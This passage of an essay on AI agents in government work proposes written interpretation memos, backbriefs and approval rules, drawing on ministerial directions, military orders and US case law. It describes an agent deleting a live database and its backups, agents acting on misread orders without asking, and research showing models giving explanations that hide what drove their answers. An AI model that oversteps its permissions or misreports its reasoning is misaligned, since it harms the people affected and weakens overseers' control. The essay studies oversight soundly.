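Many orders about backlogs would fail the feasibility standard. Clerks in US veterans' hospitals had falsified dates for years before a nationwide audit found that the waiting-time target could not be met.

The accounting officer first tries to change a proposal that fails a standard. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer must ask for a formal written direction and specify which standard the proposal fails. A minister who gives the direction orally must promptly confirm it in writing. The officer then has to follow it "without further ado" and send the papers to the government's auditor, the Treasury and two parliamentary committees. The minister then bears responsibility for the decision, according to the Institute for Government, a think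 tank. If circumstances change or the policy grows, the officer should consider whether it needs a new direction.

A ministerial direction does not make an unlawful act lawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran Britain's overseas aid department, asked for one before paying towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia. He told Civil Service World that he had objected because the dam was "wildly expensive", not on grounds of propriety or regularity. In 1994 the High Court held that the aid was unlawful. The case also helped make publishing directions routine. Since 2011 the government has published them unless the matter must stay confidential, but most earlier ones remain secret, according to its list of *Ministerial Directions*.

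The process can take a single day, as a recent exchange shows. On 16 February 2026 Little (2026), the top official in the Cabinet Office, asked the Prime Minister for a direction about a severance payment to Sir Chris Wormald, who was leaving as Cabinet Secretary. She was satisfied that the payment was regular and feasible. She asked on grounds of propriety because past practice left such payments to the Prime Minister, to avoid a conflict of interest. She also wrote that she could not conclude either way on value for money, given the complex legal position and the information she had at the time. Starmer (2026) directed her to proceed the same day, and the Cabinet Office published both letters that day in *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026).

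Little reported that she couldn't judge value for money, and the decision went to somebody with the authority to make it. The script for veterans' contracts apparently could not give such an answer. An agent should be able to report that it can't judge and have the decision referred in the same way.

The British procedure has the same gap as the German one, because it starts only when an official sees a problem in a specific proposal. A minister who says "reduce the backlog" has not yet proposed anything that could fail a standard.

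### Commander's intent and the backbrief

Armies deliberately give underspecified orders because a plan rarely works as written once fighting begins. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) tells commanders to specify the result they want and leave the method to subordinates. So that subordinates don't have to guess, a commander also writes a statement of intent, which explains the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. It can include the key tasks that the whole force must perform. The statement sets the limits within which subordinates may act on their own initiative.

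Commanders are supposed to write their statement of intent themselves and deliver it in person where possible, so that people can ask about it at once. Anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. William Slim, a British field marshal in the Second World War, recalled that others wrote his operation orders but he wrote the paragraph on what he intended to achieve.

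For the benefits office, a minister could write: "Sick people should get a correct answer sooner. By summer, half as many should be waiting. Nobody should lose a claim because of our delay." This leaves the method open, but an agent that read it could hardly justify closing thousands of incomplete files.

Very soon after receiving the order, subordinates give a confirmation brief, telling the commander how they understand it. This takes only a few minutes per person, according to Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*. It also lets the commander find gaps in the plan, as Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* points out. Later, once they have made their own plans, subordinates give a backbrief explaining how they will carry out the mission.

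Subordinates were writing back their interpretations of orders before the practice had a name. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant ordered William T. Sherman to break up an opposing army under Joseph Johnston. Grant left him free to do it in his own way but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman's reply, dated six days after Grant's letter, restated the aim in his own words and said it implied keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. If Grant had meant something else, he could have corrected Sherman before the campaign began.

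The backbrief suits AI agents better than the German and British procedures because it works even when the agent has no doubts. In the tests of incomplete instructions, agents rarely asked about limits that nobody had mentioned. An agent that sees nothing wrong with closing 5,000 files will not object or ask, but if it has to present its plan first, a person who knows the law can notice the closures before they happen. The agent can also prepare the plan in minutes.

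Soldiers share years of training, and a commander in battle wants to be understood. A ministry may lack both advantages. A minister who prefers to be misunderstood will either not write a paragraph explaining the directive's intent or write one for the press instead of for those who carry out the directive.

### Reasons that a court will accept

In the United States, it matters legally when a federal agency writes down its reasons, because judges reviewing its decision generally consider only the reasons it gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Relying on principles from earlier court cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those cases did not support the decision and refused to uphold it on other grounds the SEC might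 have used. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

*State Farm*, the 1983 case on repealing rules, also requires an agency to examine the relevant facts and give reasons that connect them to its choice. The government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because drivers could detach the belts. The Court objected that the agency had not explained why it passed over the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

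The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court called the explanation "contrived" and sent the matter back. Some of the evidence came from outside the record that the government had first produced, as some of the evidence later did in the humanities grants case.

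An interpretation memo that an official approves before the agent acts would meet the first of these demands, and a list of rejected readings would help with the second. A department could also adopt explanations written by software, such as those in SweetREX's spreadsheet, but it would have to defend them as its own.

This protection has limits. Courts review only some of what agencies do, and English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons. Even when an agency loses in court, it can often make the same decision again with better reasons, as the regulator in *Chenery* did. A claimant whose file the AI agent closed may wait years for that new decision.

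### What agencies must record about their AI systems

Current rules on AI in government require many records, but not a written interpretation of the directive an agent is carrying out. The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These systems must log events automatically, and the authorities must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to write an impact assessment, including the system's intended purpose, before using AI as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making entitles people to a meaningful explanation of how and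 why an automated system decided their case. The Australian standard recommends that agencies keep prompts and outputs.

An investigator might learn from such records that an agent received the instruction "reduce the backlog" at 9.02 and closed the first file at 9.05. None of these rules expressly requires anyone to record which interpretations the agent considered in those three minutes, or who approved the one it chose.

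Proposals for AI agents go somewhat further. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines activity logs that would record an agent's inputs and outputs. The recorded "scope of autonomy" in OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a written interpretation, but that record is for the user and OpenAI's platform, and it need not name an official who approved the interpretation.

Existing paperwork offers a template for the missing document. British accounting officers write assessments of major projects, in which they record their judgement on each of the four standards, the evidence behind it, and any shortage of time or information. A senior finance official must sign the draft first. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014) requires staff officers who choose a measure of progress to write down why they chose it, because in the army's experience people quickly forget the reasoning.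 An agency has the same problem when it replaces an AI model or when the official who typed the order leaves.

### A sample interpretation memo

This memo is for the invented benefits office, and the Benefits Act and its sections are also invented. The estimates would come from checking a sample of files.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Order, word for word | "Halve the backlog of pending claims within 90 days." Email from the minister to the head of the office, 3 March |
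| Reading A, rejected | Fewer open files: close 5,000 claims that lack documents. Section 11 requires written notice and 30 days to reply. About 3,000 of these applicants are probably eligible |
| Reading B, rejected | Faster payment: approve 5,000 claims without checks. Section 8 requires a decision on the evidence. About 400 payments would probably be wrong |
| Reading C, rejected | Lower spending: refuse 5,000 doubtful claims. This also conflicts with section 8, and the order does not mention spending |
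| Reading D, chosen | More decisions of the usual quality. A claim leaves the backlog only when staff decide it on the evidence or the applicant withdraws it in writing |
| Legal basis | Section 8, and section 1, which states that the Act exists to support people who are too ill to work |
| Order of work | Oldest claims first, but terminally ill applicants before everyone else |
| Expected effects | 7,000 claims pending on 1 June, the minister's deadline, and 5,000 on 31 July. Many eligible people will still be waiting |
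| What the agent may do | Sort claims, ask applicants and clinics for missing documents, draft decisions for staff |
| Actions ruled out | Closing claims for missing documents, registering claims as enquiries, changing the evidence rules, choosing easy claims to improve the figure |
| Question to the minister | Do you accept 31 July, or will you pay for two-thirds more capacity? |
| Answer | "I accept 31 July. Send me the figures monthly." The minister, 6 March |
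| Approval | The agent drafted this memo on 4 March. The head of the office approved it on 6 March |
| Review | On 15 April, or earlier if the law changes or new claims raise the total |

One such page would cover all 10,000 claims, and an auditor could check 100 of the agent's actions against it. Claimants and their lawyers could also see what the office thought it was doing, which the humanities scholars could not learn from their termination notices.

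The list of actions ruled out may be the most useful entry in the memo, because the office can enforce it in software. Ji and colleagues based the three kinds of vagueness in their test on a US access control standard. Under that standard, a computer system checks who is asking, what they want to do, to which object, and in what setting before granting permission. The office could use the memo to fill in those four fields and block the agent from closing claims until someone approves a different memo.

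The legal part is easy under the invented Act, but real statutes often allow more than one reading, and the memo would then have to include the milder ones. The Dutch tax authority would have had to record in 2009 that the government's lawyer had suggested smaller allowances, decided case by case, and explain why it preferred the harsh rule. It might still have chosen that rule, but later ministers and judges would have known that it had considered an alternative.

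### When an agent should ask

Under a simple rule, the agent should ask before acting when the expected harm from misreading the order is greater than the harm from waiting. That is, it should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that it has misread the order, *L* is the harm if it has, and *D* is the harm from the delay.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has misread an order, and acting on the misreading would cost $1.5 million. The expected loss from acting without asking is $150,000. If waiting a day for an answer costs $20,000, the agent should ask. With these costs, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1.3 per cent.

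Asking a question is worth only the expected loss that the answer prevents. If the minister's reply is likely to cut the chance of a mistake from 10 per cent to 5, asking saves an expected $75,000, which is still well above the cost of a day's delay.

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how fast people reply. At $20,000 a day, a full answer is worth waiting for only if it arrives within seven and a half days. An agent whose minister always takes two weeks would therefore learn to stop asking, which would suit a minister who prefers not to know. The office can prevent much of this by giving the agent other work to do while it waits. If the agent collects missing documents in that time, the delay may cost $2,000 a day instead of $20,000, and the answer would be worth waiting for up to 75 days.

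Estimating *p* is harder, because an agent that has misread an order usually doesn't know it. The office could give the order to several models, several times each, and see whether they choose the same reading. Disagreement would be a good reason to ask, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the reading is right, since all the models might share the same mistake.

### Harm that does not fit the sum

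The sum handles irreversible harm poorly because it counts every loss as money that somebody can later repay. When a claimant has died or lost a home, no payment may be enough to put things right. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly supposed to work on a test version of the system. It deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car rental businesses that relied on it. Waiting would have kept both choices open. The sum should weigh more heavily against an action that removes the chance to learn and change course, but nobody knows how much more.

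An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The agent applies the same reading of an order to every file, so a 10 per cent chance of misreading it means a 10 per cent chance that thousands of people suffer at once and a 90 per cent chance that nobody does, rather than harm to one applicant in ten.

A rule of asking only when the expected loss exceeds the cost of asking works even less well for rights. If a claim is worth $100 and the agent is 90 per cent sure it is invalid, the expected loss from refusing it is $10, and hardly any question costs less than that to ask. The rule would therefore protect people with large claims better than people with small ones. But if the law gives every claimant notice and a chance to reply, an office can't withhold them because the claim is small.

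The US Supreme Court used a similar comparison in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether officials had to hold a full hearing before stopping a disabled man's benefits. It weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interests, including its costs. It held that officials could stop the payments first, partly because he could get the money back if he won later. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridge family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and had to sleep in one bed.

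The Court did its weighing in public, for a whole class of cases, and claimants kept the right to written notice and a reply. An agent would do its weighing out of sight and could reach a different answer each week. It would be safer for the office to list the actions that always need a written answer, such as stopping a payment, closing a claim, deleting a record or changing a rule that affects every file. The agent would then do its own weighing only for actions not on the list.

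### Approvals that nobody reads

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Ji and colleagues note that the company used this "approval fatigue" to justify a mode in which its agent needs permission less often.

A high approval rate can also mean that earlier checks worked. Before the mass cancellations, the heads of the National Endowment for the Humanities accepted their advisory council's recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time", according to testimony that McMahon cites, because they trusted the peer review. Outside experts, the agency's staff and the council had all examined the applications before they reached the head. An agent's requests to run commands have usually had no such scrutiny, so approving 93 per cent of them is more worrying.

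The best way to stop officials from approving requests without reading them is to ask less often, about larger decisions. If an official spent 30 seconds on each of 10,000 claims, approving them all would take 83 hours, and by the second day the official would have stopped reading. One memo covering the whole order deserves an hour of careful attention. The agent could also present the four interpretations without recommending one, so the official has to choose instead of just clicking "yes". Auditors could occasionally insert a memo with an obvious legal mistake to check whether officials are still reading.

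Even a procedure meant for rare cases can become less effective when it is used too often. British ministers issued so many directions during the pandemic that each risked getting "lost in the noise", the Institute for Government warned. An office whose agent produced 50 memos a week would run the same risk.

### Empty phrases and false explanations

Memos may also fill up with boilerplate. Starmer's reply to Little is a few sentences long and mostly repeats the considerations she had offered him, without assessing whether the payment was good value. It still establishes who decided, which is half the purpose of a direction. But a language model can easily produce pages of plausible reasons for anything, so the problem would grow. Approvers should reject any memo that would fit a different order equally well. The sample memo, by contrast, includes a forecast of 7,000 pending claims on 1 June,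 which can be checked by 2 June.

A more technical objection is that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An agent could likewise write that it had put the oldest claims first when it had actually favoured those easiest to process.

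People do this too, as the census case showed, and the Supreme Court responded by comparing the stated reason with the other evidence. An auditor can do the same with an agent. If the memo specifies the oldest claims first, the dates in the register will show whether the agent obeyed. The office can also give the memo to a different model, without the original conversation, and see whether it handles the same files the same way. The memo is therefore more useful as a commitment about what the agent will do than as an account of how it thinks. An agent might still follow the memo in every respect that auditors check while discriminating in some way nobody thought to measure.

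### Secrecy and delay

Officials may object less frankly if they expect their objections to become public. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages considered this risk when a member of parliament asked about objections by the heads of federal agencies. Officials find it easier to object when few people will learn of it, and publicity could expose them to hostility or harm their careers. The service suggested anonymous answers or closed committee meetings as a compromise. An official who has to approve an agent's memo may have the same fears. Publishing a memo could also help people cheat, for example by revealing which claims the office checks least.

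These are reasons to delay or limit publication, not to leave the memo unwritten. Under British rules, when a direction must stay confidential, the accounting officer still sends it to the auditor and the committees, and explains when publication should become possible. The public has to trust that this happens, however. When asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers* that the government does not publish such information.

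In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the US Supreme Court sensibly held that agencies may withhold internal advice given before a decision, but not the opinions that explain a final decision and serve as the agency's working law. An early draft of a memo would count as advice, while a memo that an official has approved and that an agent applies to thousands of people looks much more like working law.

Asking first causes delay, and applicants bear much of the harm. But Little had her answer on the day she asked, and a confirmation brief takes minutes. Her case was easier than most, since the Prime Minister wanted the payment approved and officials had surely discussed it beforehand. A minister with a hundred memos to read would be slower. For urgent cases, an office could copy the German emergency rule and let a senior official order the agent to act at once, provided the official confirms the order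 in writing afterwards. The office should not extend this rule to closing claims, because that can always wait a week.

### Leaders who answer vaguely on purpose

Suppose the agent asks whether it may close claims that lack documents, and the minister's office replies, "Use your judgement." The minister has now been vague twice, and an agent that treats the reply as permission is still guessing what the minister wants. The British procedure suggests a better default. An accounting officer who thinks a plan fails the standards waits for a direction rather than acting on a hint. Similarly, the office could treat anything other than a clear written yes as a no for every action on its list.

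The minister can still have the closures, but she has to ask for them explicitly, in writing that others can read. If she refuses, the memo will show when she was asked, how she replied and that she understood the question, which makes it much better evidence than an unrecorded conversation.

This default favours the existing rules, even though some voters will have elected the minister to change them. A coalition that agreed on "tighter eligibility" only because nobody defined it may never tell the agent what the phrase means, and the agent would then go on paying everyone who qualifies under the current law. That seems right, because the coalition has not decided to take the benefit away from anyone until its partners agree on who should lose it.

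An impatient manager could bypass these requirements by deleting the instruction that makes the agent ask. The case register should therefore reject any closure without the number of an approved memo, and someone outside the office should control that setting.
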